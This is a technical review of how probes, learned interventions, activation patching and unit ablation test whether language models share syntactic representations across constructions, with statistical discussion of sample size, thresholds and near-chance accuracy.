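The first term can be positive or negative, depending on the angle between $\Delta$ and $r$. If $\Delta$ has length 1.5 and $r$ has length 0.2, the change can be anything from $-0.56$ to $+0.64$, which covers every median subject-verb change that Chen and Chin report. A change of sign rules out explanations in which extra material can only lengthen distances, as Chen and Chin argue, but it could still result from other differences between the sentences. The agreement between models suggests a common cause, but that cause could also be a difference in wording, since all the models received the same test sentences and all the probes learned from the same treebank.

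For Kennedy's sentences, one such cause is the meaning of the main verb. Suppose "wanted" and "seemed" affect the hidden states of all later words differently. These effects cancel when the probe compares "annoy" with "him", but not when it compares either word with "they". The predicted pattern would then appear without any difference in structure, and the baseline pair would not reveal the problem. Kennedy's statistical model does compare the difference between the two verb classes with the variation among the six verbs in each. But the classes also differ in meaning, since most of the control verbs describe wishes and attitudes. Kennedy does not try to separate the two explanations entirely, and suggests that the extra role of the control subject could also produce the result.

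The probe's large errors are another reason for caution. On the baseline pair, the probe overestimates the distance by 0.50, more than twice the difference between control and raising for "they" and "annoy". Kennedy also excluded the roughly 12% of word pairs that the probe had connected wrongly. This removed more raising pairs than control pairs, which could create a difference if the excluded distances were long. The excluded distances would have to average about 14.5 in both conditions to erase the difference for "they" and "annoy", which is implausible, but an average of only about 5 would erase the weaker difference for "to".

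Chen and Chin's main result avoids the problem of a shared trace, because both words in the subject-verb pair follow the main verb. However, the infinitival questions also have "to" between the two words, and the bias found by Diego-Simón and colleagues would lengthen the distance between them. Only the shorter distance in finite questions needs another explanation, and phase theory doesn't clearly predict it. In Chen and Chin's analysis, a phase boundary between "he" and "ate" increases their distance while the larger phase they share reduces it, and the theory doesn't determine which effect should be stronger.

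The training treebank's annotation might be a simpler explanation for the shorter distance. In some analyses, "him" in "expect him to eat" is the object of "expect", which puts it two links from "eat". If the treebank also treats "him" in "see him eat" this way, a probe that had learned its annotation would give "he" and "ate" a shorter distance, because "he" can only be the subject of "ate". Chen and Chin mention the object analysis but argue that only a constant distance matters. An automatic parser found the same subject-verb distance in all three conditions for 98.8% of their items, but its output may not match the annotation the probe learned from. Checking comparable sentences in the training treebank would help test this explanation.

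They also ran a control with "expect" as the main verb in both the finite question, "What did she expect he ate?", and the infinitival one, "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was longer than the finite distance in all 13 models, so differences between main verbs cannot explain that ordering, but it could also be explained by the extra word "to". The finite distance was shorter than the distance in the bare questions in nine models and longer in four. The evidence for the full sign reversal is therefore weaker in this control than in the main experiment.

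The strongest control replaces the hidden state at the main verb with one from another condition and leaves the words of the question unchanged. Putting the state of a finite-clause verb such as "think" into an infinitival question should lengthen the distance from "what" to the lower subject and shorten the distance from that subject to its verb. The opposite replacement should reverse both effects. All four changes had the predicted sign in eight of the 13 models. The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, while swaps between verbs of the same class usually had much smaller effects and no consistent direction.

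This makes a purely surface explanation less likely, but the control swaps don't account for how well the new verb fits the rest of the sentence. Replacing "expect" with "think" at an early layer is close to giving the model "What did she think him to eat?", which is ungrammatical, whereas swapping "think" for "believe" leaves an ordinary question. A general reaction to ungrammaticality would probably shift a distance the same way whichever verb replaced the other, so it doesn't easily explain the opposite signs, but sensitivity to which words usually follow each verb might.

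| Study | Controls offered | Most useful missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Maudslay and Cotterell | Identical trees; baselines that ignore words or context | A probe trained on nonsense sentences |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Adverbs that add distance without nouns; raw hidden states | A probe trained on the designed constructions |
| Kennedy | A word pair inside the lower clause; six verbs of each type | Control and raising verbs matched in meaning |
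| Chen and Chin | One main verb for two conditions; replaced hidden states | The training treebank's own analysis of the test constructions |

Kennedy's study and Chen and Chin's would both benefit from a second probe, trained to predict how many words separate each pair in the sentence instead of how many links separate them in the parse tree. If this probe produced the same differences on the same designed sentences, those differences would not depend on a probe having learned syntactic trees. Chen and Chin could also separately analyse the items whose lower subject is a noun phrase such as "the student", which has the same form in every condition. This would remove the contrast between "he" and "him", though the one between "ate" and "eat" would remain.

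## Interventions and behaviour as checks on probe transfer

A probe that succeeds on an unfamiliar construction has found a code that both constructions share, but the language model may not use that code to predict words. In the earlier example, where a hidden state is $s(a+c_k)$ plus noise, a probe trained on construction A labels 67% of B sentences correctly because of the shared vector $a$. If the model's later layers responded only to the construction-specific vectors $c_A$ and $c_B$, the probe would still score 67%, but changing the hidden state along $a$ would not affect any prediction.

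An intervention tests whether the model uses the code that constructions A and B share. The researcher finds a direction using sentences with construction A, shifts the hidden states of sentences with construction B along that direction, and checks whether the model's next-word prediction changes accordingly. A failure is hard to interpret, because the researcher may have altered the hidden states at the wrong layer or word. The null result that Lu and colleagues got when they tried to steer their models therefore does not show that the models do not use what the probes found.

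### Swapping one value between two sentences

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but appears at the front of its clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. A model that tracks the filler should predict a full stop after "liked" in this sentence. It should predict an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked", which has no filler.

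Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the direction that carries this difference. The method takes a base sentence without a filler and a source sentence with one, and runs both through the model. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be their hidden states at the same layer and position, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces the base sentence's hidden state with

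$$h'=h_b+(v^{\top}h_s-v^{\top}h_b)\,v$$

The new state has the source's value along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. For example, if $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $h_b=(1,\,2)$ and $h_s=(3,\,-1)$, the values along $v$ are 2.2 and 1.0. Moving $h_b$ by $-1.2$ along $v$ gives $(0.28,\,1.04)$, which has the source's value of 1.0. The model then continues its computation from the altered state.

Training adjusts $v$ to maximise the probability of the source sentence's continuation after the swap, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training a probe also produces a direction, but fits it to labels instead of the model's output.

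To measure the effect, Boguraev and colleagues used a log odds ratio from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. Let $y_b$ be the base sentence's continuation and $y_s$ the source's, and let $p$ and $p'$ be their probabilities in the base sentence before and after the intervention. Then

$$\text{odds}=\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

If "him" is four times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is three times as probable as "him" afterwards, the result is $\log 12$, or about 2.5. A value of zero means the swap did not change the ratio between the two probabilities.

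### Seven constructions and two controls

The seven constructions all move the object of a verb, and each has a partner without a filler. Swaps can run in either direction within a pair.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
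| Main-clause question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

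The agreement control contrasts "The boy that the man liked **is**" with "The boys that the man liked **are**". Both sentences contain a filler and a gap, so an intervention that moves only filler information should not change the verb. The other control contrasts "Once some man ran **.**" with "Today that boy liked **him**" to test whether the intervention simply changes the probability of a full stop. Before the verb, these two sentences differ only in words that do not affect what comes next, so this control is informative only for interventions at the verb.

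Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for every layer and every word position from the filler onwards, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each training set had 200 sentences and their 200 partners, drawn either from one construction or from all but one. The researchers tested the smallest model on 400 new sentences per construction and the two larger models on 96. At each position, they took the highest average odds across layers and divided it by the corresponding average for the training constructions. A value of 1 means the intervention worked as well on the new construction as on those in the training set.

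### How far the interventions transferred

The interventions transferred widely. Their effects on held-out constructions were significantly larger than on either control at every position in the one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in the two-clause ones. The published regression coefficients for the 1.4-billion-parameter model imply these average log odds:

| Position of the swap | Familiar construction, same animacy | Held-out construction, same animacy | Familiar construction, other animacy | Held-out construction, other animacy |
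|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

When animacy is unchanged, the effect on a held-out construction is 94% as large as on a familiar one at the verb, but only 49% as large at the filler. The verb comes right before the predicted word, so the constructions may have little in common there except that the model is preparing its output. The verb control is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Transfer at "the" and the noun is weaker but more informative about a shared filler code, because the model has not yet reached the gap at those positions.

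At three of the four positions, changing animacy within a familiar construction reduces the effect more than changing the construction does. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the way people repeat a sentence pattern more readily when its words also recur. The answer words may also contribute, since the continuation without a filler is often "him" for people and "it" for things. A direction that partly suppresses "him" would work less well on sentences where the continuation is "it".

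Boguraev and colleagues suggest that frequency partly explains why some constructions were better sources or sinks. Relative clauses appear 504 times in their reference corpus of 16,622 sentences, embedded questions 308 times, main-clause questions 82 times, clefts 20 times, and pseudo-clefts and topicalisations six times each. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from interventions trained on others, as if the model processed them with mechanisms developed for common ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this pattern well, but topicalisations benefited little despite being just as rare. The researchers attribute this exception, and the weak transfer from the common relative clauses, to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only seven constructions.

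They also tested interventions trained on one-clause sentences on two-clause sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The interventions worked from "who" to "nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause will follow. Their effect dropped at "said", rose gradually over the next few words, and was clearly above the controls again at "liked". Interventions trained on two-clause sentences worked much better on these sentences.

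Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the models handle main and embedded clauses with different mechanisms. The drop at "said" is weak evidence for this, because the interventions used there came from verbs like "liked", where the gap follows immediately. "Said" is a different kind of verb, and the filler's gap comes later in the sentence. The recovery at the final verb suggests that at least the last step is partly shared.

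The figures show one standard error either way, which is about a 68% confidence interval if the errors are roughly normal. The mixed-effects models include random effects for the training set and the test construction, but seven constructions, two of them nearly identical, give only a rough estimate of that variation. The regressions use averages over sentences and the best layer at each position, so they don't separately measure the uncertainty from sampling sentences, choosing the layer or retraining the direction. The comparisons with the controls used t-tests, which have no terms for results that share a training set or test construction.

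### Why retraining studies found less transfer

Earlier studies trained language models on one filler-gap construction and found little transfer to others. According to Boguraev and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on small corpora struggled with two complex filler-gap constructions unless the researchers added suitable examples. Howitt and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on particular filler-gap constructions and found little improvement on others. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that Chang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on child-directed language also struggled to generalise across constructions.

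These results are compatible with the intervention results. Retraining measures whether examples of one construction are enough to teach a model another, whereas the interventions measure whether a model that has already seen every construction processes them in similar ways. A model could learn two constructions separately and only later use the same mechanism for both.

Kumon and Yanaka examined Pythia at several points in its 143,000 training steps. By step 4,000, the mechanism for embedded questions was about as strong as in the final model, but at step 10,000 the mechanism for pseudo-clefts had still not reached full strength. The final model used the same components for both constructions, but training on embedded questions, the more common one, had not immediately given it full command of pseudo-clefts.

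### Can a learned intervention overfit?

The direction in distributed alignment search is itself the product of training, so it may fit peculiarities of the training sentences. It can also force a change that the model would not normally make. Arora and colleagues tested this by training interventions to produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, much like the control tasks for probes. They also used the weights of ordinary linear probes as the direction $v$, which makes the comparison directly relevant to probing. These are the averages over 29 grammatical tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model:

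| Source of the direction | Log odds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.58 | 2.99 |
| Linear probe | 3.48 | 4.08 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Selectivity here adjusts the raw effect for success on the arbitrary pairings. Distributed alignment search had by far the largest raw effect, which is one reason Boguraev and colleagues chose it, but linear probes had higher selectivity in every Pythia model with 160 million or more parameters. The table shows that a direction trained only to decode a property can change the model's predictions substantially. However, Arora and colleagues tested new sentences with the same constructions as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether probe directions keep this effect in other constructions.

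Kumon and Yanaka tested for overfitting directly, using the same seven constructions. They trained directions with the leave-one-out design and tested them on two sets of sentences from the held-out construction. One set used the training vocabulary, and the other used entirely different words and a different template. The directions failed to generalise to the second set, and changing the learning rate or training length made little difference. Because the second set changed both the words and the template, the experiment does not show which caused the failure, but it casts doubt on learned directions tested only with familiar vocabulary.

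Kumon and Yanaka compared these directions with activation patching, which needs no training. Patching copies the whole output of a model component, such as an attention head, which moves information between words, from the source sentence to the base sentence. In Pythia 1B, the same few heads in the middle layers were important in all seven constructions, and this pattern stayed consistent with new vocabulary. A control task about capital cities produced a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had shared mechanisms for filler-gap constructions.

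They then amplified three of these heads and measured accuracy on BLiMP. Accuracy on the filler-gap datasets improved or stayed the same, including on sentences with missing subjects, although they had found the heads using only sentences with missing objects.

Patching therefore supports the claim that filler-gap constructions share mechanisms, but it does not fully replace the learned intervention. It swaps a head's entire output between two sentences of the same construction, so it can't show whether two constructions encode the filler along the same direction. The same head could carry the filler along a different direction for each construction.

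A learned direction can also make a model seem to use more of a shared code than it does. In the earlier example, later layers respond to $c_A$ and $c_B$ but not to the shared vector $a$. Suppose $a$ has length 1 and the other two vectors have length 2, and we swap the values of two B sentences along construction A's mass-mean direction, $a+c_A$. Those values differ only because of $a$, but the swap also adds some of $c_A$, which affects the output. The effect is 20% as large as in construction A, even though the model doesn't use the shared code. Partial transfer can therefore be an artefact of the intervention, but this explanation is less plausible when a direction keeps nearly all its effect on new words and constructions.

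*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) provides another check by comparing transfer with the model's own predictions. It trains directions on ordinary embedded questions and tests them on sentences that take the filler from one of two joined verb phrases, as in "I know what the man went out and bought". English allows this much more readily in some sentences than in others. The interventions worked better where the model more strongly predicted a gap. If the directions simply forced the expected word, there would be less reason for their effect to vary with those predictions.

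### Units that respond to each rule

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of individual units, the single numbers that make up a hidden state, at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of the 67 BLiMP datasets, they ranked the units by a t-statistic computed on absolute activations and kept the top 1% across all layers. They did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

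Cross-validation here measures whether the method selects the same units from different parts of a dataset, not how accurately a probe predicts labels. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units across datasets. Random selections would share 1%, and selections based on arbitrary labels for grammatical sentences shared 1.03%. With five parts, 21% to 84% of the selected units appeared in all five selections. This is a stricter test, and each part had only 200 sentence pairs instead of 500.

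The selections also overlapped more than chance with those from three other collections of agreement or filler-gap sentences. Overlap between different BLiMP datasets varied a good deal between phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Overlap within the phenomenon | Overlap with other phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Pronoun agreement | 23.10% | 7.78% |
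| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.18% | 5.16% |
| Polarity items | 6.78% | 3.45% |
| Quantifiers | 2.14% | 3.02% |

The three kinds of agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% for other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models. But they also selected units that responded to replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, and these had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. Most other grammatical phenomena overlapped less with agreement, so the agreement units seem to respond partly to changes of vocabulary.

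To test whether the units affect behaviour, the researchers selected them using half of each dataset, switched them off, and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. Accuracy was the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

| Units switched off | Replacement value | Fall in accuracy, selected units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
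|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones in every version, but the difference was only about two points in the last two rows. The effect also varied between models. In the main test, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and 0.76 in DeepSeek. The average drop across the five models other than Gemma and Mistral was 3.9 points. The researchers switched off units selected on one dataset and tested on that same dataset, so the experiment does not show that units shared by two kinds of agreement support both.

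The low overlap for filler-gap dependencies appears to conflict with the interventions, but individual units and directions can give different answers. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 units. In every construction, the label shifts all of them by 0.1, up for grammatical sentences and down for ungrammatical ones. It also shifts ten units by a further 1, and each construction has its own ten. The top 1% for A and the top 1% for B then have no units in common. Yet if every unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a mass-mean probe trained on A has an accuracy on B of

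$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{12}{\sqrt{22}}\right)=0.995$$

Each label vector has a squared length of 22, and the dot product of the two vectors is 12. A weak signal spread over many units therefore supports nearly perfect transfer without appearing in the selections. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss signals that are spread out or lie along combinations of units.

The overlap analysis could also count a unit as shared when a probe that relied on it would fail to transfer. The method ignores the sign of activations, so it could select a unit that takes large positive values in one construction and large negative values in another. A probe that relied on that unit would fail on the second construction.

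### Parse-probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Another check on probes is whether models with higher probe scores behave more grammatically. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compares 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained the structural probe and two other parse-tree probes on newspaper text, then applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They used regressions to test whether the share of correct links predicted how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair.

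Probe scores did not reliably predict BLiMP accuracy. Over all of BLiMP, the structural probe's coefficient was 0.133, with a p-value of 0.117 and an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.05. One of the other probes gave almost the same result, and the third had a coefficient of zero. The structural probe's p-value implies a 95% interval from about $-0.04$ to 0.30. At the upper end, a ten-point increase in probe score would correspond to a three-point increase in BLiMP accuracy, so the data are consistent with a modest relationship. Several of the 32 models come from the same families, so the sample provides less information than 32 unrelated models would.

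Of the 13 phenomena the researchers analysed separately, only pronoun agreement had a significant relationship with probe scores, for two of the three probes. The researchers doubt that this reflects syntax, because a control probe trained to predict similarities in word meaning, with no syntactic training, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms such as past participles. A probe can therefore predict a single phenomenon for reasons unrelated to syntax. However, the control probe does not explain the pronoun result, since adding it to that regression barely changed the parse probes' coefficients.

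For each sentence in four difficult BLiMP datasets on agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the researchers also checked whether the structural probe found the link most relevant to the rule, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the datasets, the probe and the model disagreed on 40% to 60% of sentences for most models, with one right and the other wrong. If the model chose correctly half the time, unrelated results would also disagree on 50% of sentences.

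A parse probe's score is a poor measure of a model's grammatical competence because it depends on how easily a linear map recovers the annotators' trees. A model can assign higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks" without encoding a complete tree in a linearly recoverable form. It could also encode the right tree and fail to use it.

None of this rules out transfer within a model. The study compares different models, whereas a transfer test checks whether one model encodes a property the same way in two constructions. The parse probes scored in a similar range on BLiMP's artificial sentences and on the newspaper text, so they did transfer to new material. The study included no interventions and didn't test grammaticality probes, whose training target is closer to the judgement that BLiMP measures.

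### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The evidence is most consistent for agreement. Probes transfer well between agreement datasets, the most responsive units overlap, and the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in one construction also works in several others. These methods have different weaknesses, so similar results across them are informative. They could still all be detecting a mismatch in number.

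For filler-gap dependencies, the interventions and patching both provide evidence for shared processing. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on randomly damaged text, so their results on filler-gap errors provide little evidence about transfer from one filler-gap construction to another. The unit analysis is the main evidence against sharing, but it is weak because the analysis can miss shared processing.

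The results for "any" and "ever" conflict more clearly. Jumelet and colleagues' probes suggested that a two-layer LSTM encodes the relevant environments in largely the same way. Kumon and Yanaka patched eight of these constructions in Pythia and found that the important components varied between them, with no single shared mechanism. The models differ, so both results may be right. A model could also encode the environments alike but use different components to act on them. Amplifying the three filler-gap heads improved accuracy on polarity items, island effects, pronoun binding and agreement across intervening phrases. These heads may carry information over long distances for many rules, so even the polarity constructions may share some components.

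Li and Kim's grammaticality probes transferred across many unrelated phenomena, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit that was in the top 1% for all 67 datasets. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general syntax units, but both findings are compatible with a general signal spread thinly over many units. To test whether such a signal affects behaviour, a researcher could take the direction Li and Kim's probe learned from one BLiMP dataset, swap values along it in sentences from another, and measure whether the model's preference for the grammatical continuation changes.

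## What accuracies near chance can and cannot show

Suppose a probe trained on several other constructions labels clefts as grammatical or ungrammatical and gets half of them right. The model may still have a code for grammaticality that covers clefts. The 50% can come from a test set too small to show a real effect, a misplaced decision threshold, two opposite results that cancel, or a test on which guessing does not score 50%. The probe may also have learned a cue peculiar to its training constructions and missed a code that covers both those constructions and clefts.

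### Too few test sentences

Guessing gets 24 of 48 balanced sentences right on average. It gets 30 or more right 5.6% of the time and 31 or more right 3.0% of the time. A probe therefore needs 31 correct, or 65%, to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Probes with a real but moderate ability would often miss that mark:

| True accuracy | Probability of at least 31 correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| 55% | 12% |
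| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 70% | 83% |

A researcher can work out the necessary sample size in advance. Let $p$ be the smallest accuracy worth detecting. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed accuracy must differ from 50% by 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true accuracy must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, which gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^{2}$$

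Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% takes about 190 sentences, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 780. A one-sided test would need only about 620 for the 55% comparison, but it would not detect accuracies far below 50%, which can be as informative as those far above. The formula assumes independent sentences. In the earlier example of ten templates with a within-template correlation of 0.1, the effective number of sentences could never exceed 100, so adding more sentences from those templates would not be enough for either comparison.

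As a control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the trained weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with random ones, then trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. Three of the probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, and the mass-mean probe reached 0.58. They tested on 30% of the 164 statements, or about 49. With a test set of that size, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.08, so 0.58 is only about one standard error above chance. With the trained weights, all four probes had AUCs of 1.0.

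### Showing that an accuracy is close to chance

An accuracy that is not significantly different from 50% may also be consistent with much higher accuracies. For 26 correct out of 48, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.40 to 0.67. This result is about as consistent with a true accuracy of 60% as with 50%, so it does not establish "chance performance".

An equivalence test can support the claim that accuracy is near chance. The researcher chooses a margin, such as five percentage points, within which a difference from 50% would not matter, then runs two one-sided tests. One tests against the hypothesis that the true accuracy is 45% or lower, and the other against the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

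If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the test can fail on either side. For 80% power, each side can account for at most 10% of the failures, which corresponds to 1.282 standard errors. The required number of independent sentences is therefore

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\times0.5}{0.05}\right)^{2}\approx860$$

With fewer than about 270 sentences, the interval is wider than the margin and the test can't succeed, whatever the accuracy. The test for equivalence and the ordinary test against 50% answer different questions, so all four combinations of results are possible:

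| Correct answers | 90% interval | Differs from 50%? | Within five points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 48 (54%) | 42% to 66% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 459 of 900 (51%) | 48% to 54% | Not shown | Shown |
| 486 of 900 (54%) | 51% to 57% | Shown | Not shown |
| 5,200 of 10,000 (52%) | 51% to 53% | Shown | Shown |

The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results and explain why smaller effects would not matter. Five points is also the minimum advantage that Li and Kim require for success, but a probe can fail their criterion without passing an equivalence test. Their probes scored around 50% on the BLiMP datasets where they failed. Each of these datasets has 2,000 sentences, so too few sentences is unlikely to be the explanation, although all the sentences in a dataset follow similar templates.

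### A threshold in the wrong place

A probe can rank the sentences of a new construction almost perfectly and still label half of them wrongly. Suppose grammatical clefts have probe scores around 3.0 and ungrammatical ones around 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The training sentences put the threshold at 0. Nearly every cleft then counts as grammatical and accuracy is 50%. But a random grammatical cleft outscores a random ungrammatical one with probability

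$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.0-1.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}}\right)=\Phi(2.12)=0.98$$

This happens when the probe's direction $\theta$ also picks up differences between constructions that are unrelated to the label. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average hidden states of the training construction A and the test construction B, moving from A to B adds $\theta^{\top}(m_B-m_A)$ to every score. Differences in length, punctuation or an extra function word could cause this shift.

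The researcher has several ways to remove the effect of the shift. All but the first row of this table use some information from the new construction:

| Scoring method | What it takes from the clefts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training threshold | Nothing | 0.50 |
| AUC | Labels, for scoring only | 0.98 |
| Comparing the members of each pair | Which sentences belong together, and that exactly one is grammatical | 0.98 |
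| Recentring on the average cleft | Unlabelled sentences and the balance of the classes | 0.93 |
| Choosing the best threshold | Labels, for fitting the threshold | 0.93 |

The figure for pairs holds if the two scores in a pair vary independently. If the members share a topic that affects both scores, comparing the scores is even more accurate.

AUC and paired comparison are appropriate when the claim is that one direction separates the classes in both constructions. They do not show that the trained classifier would work on clefts, because neither measure provides a threshold for judging a single cleft. AUC also needs to be computed separately for each construction, because pooling them can hide the separation. Suppose grammatical training sentences score around 0.75 and ungrammatical ones around $-0.75$, with the same spread as the clefts. The AUC is 0.98 within each construction but 0.78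 when the two are pooled, because ungrammatical clefts usually score higher than grammatical training sentences.

Recentring subtracts the average hidden state of the new construction before applying the probe. It needs no labels, but it works well only if the classes are balanced. If 80% of the clefts were grammatical, their average score would be 2.7, and a threshold there would give an accuracy of 0.78, slightly worse than calling every cleft grammatical. Marks and Tegmark always centred their data, appropriately for their interest in directions, but their accuracies are therefore for a probe already adjusted using a sample of the new sentences. Estimating the average from separate sentences at least keeps the test items out of the adjustment.

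Choosing the threshold that works best on the test labels is harder to defend. A probe with random scores would average 58% at its best threshold on 48 balanced sentences, and 52% on 1,000. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study of 18 datasets on a Llama 2 model, mostly avoids thresholds by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. For two datasets that aren't grouped this way, it uses the best threshold. These datasets are large enough that the bias is probably small, but the same method would be seriously misleading on a few dozen sentences. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of labelled clefts would remove the bias.

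Another approach is to learn from the training data how the threshold should vary. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different thresholds, and that scores along their truth direction shrank as statements grew longer. Their classifier therefore uses a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens. After training on both kinds of statement, it averaged 75.1% accuracy on statements joined by "and" or "or", compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. The two methods also learn different truth directions, so the better threshold may not explain the whole difference. Unlike recentring, this method needs no examples of the new type of statement beyond the one being judged.

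### Opposite results that cancel

An average can hide results that point in opposite directions. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (Wilson, Petty and Frank, 2023) gives two examples from older BERT-family models. The researchers taught each model an invented verb, "blork", using active sentences in which six nouns always appeared as subjects and six others always as objects. They chose nouns that had shown no clear preference for either position. Then they tested whether the model had learned where these nouns belong in other constructions. They used the model's own probabilities rather than a probe, and counted a noun as correct if it was more probable in its proper position than in the other one.

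On passives, one BERT model was right for 35.0% of the subject nouns and 65.0% of the object nouns, an average of 50.0%. In "The clock was blorked by the girl", the object noun should come first and the subject noun should follow "by", so the model chose the first position for 65% of the nouns of both kinds. Its choices therefore carried no information about which nouns had been subjects. The average reflects this accurately, but only the separate figures show the bias towards the first position.

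Separate accuracies for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cannot always distinguish this case from a threshold shift. The probe in the cleft example was right on nearly 100% of grammatical sentences and 0% of ungrammatical ones, which also averages to 50%, yet its scores ranked them well. Telling the two cases apart requires the continuous scores. Wilson and colleagues compared log probabilities as well as counting correct choices, and found no systematic preference for the right positions in passives.

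Cancellation between constructions means something else. These are results for another model, a version of BERT trained from a different random start:

| Example | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The girl has blorked the clock. | Subject noun, verb, object noun | 80.4% |
| Which clock has the girl blorked? | Object noun, subject noun, verb | 49.8% |
| Which girl was the clock blorked by? | Subject noun, object noun, verb | 51.0% |
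| The clock was blorked by the girl. | Object noun, verb, subject noun | 21.4% |

Wilson and colleagues think the model had learned a template in which one group of nouns comes before the verb and the other comes after it. The template gives the right answer in the first row, the wrong answer in the last, and no answer in the middle two, where both nouns precede the verb. If so, the middle two results are near 50% because the template doesn't apply, while the average of all four is near 50% because the first and last results offset each other. That average, 51%, would by itself suggest that the model had learned nothing.

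Seven of the eight models scored below 50% on passives with the object noun first. One possible explanation is that the models treated "blork" like the English verbs that have no ordinary passive, such as "cost" and "resemble". Before any training on "blork", the models already relied on word order in the same way for passives of "cost", though not for passives of "have". Wilson and colleagues therefore accept that the passive results are ambiguous. They give more weight to the questions and clefts, which even verbs like "cost" allow and on which the models were mostly near chance.

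### Below chance: truth probes and the word "not"

Accuracy reliably below chance shows that the hidden states contain information about the label. If a probe labels 10% of balanced sentences correctly, reversing its answers gives 90%, which no uninformed procedure could achieve consistently. The test labels are needed only to decide whether to reverse the answers. A shifted threshold alone can't explain accuracy below chance, because as long as the correct class tends to score higher, moving the threshold can lower accuracy on balanced data to 50% but no further.

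The best-studied example comes from research on truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method of training small neural networks to detect true statements. They trained the networks on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. At three layers of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated statements about companies, it ranged from 43% to 56%.

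Levinstein and Herrmann then added affirmative versions of the test statements and some negated statements on the other topic to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that happens to correlate with truth in affirmative statements.

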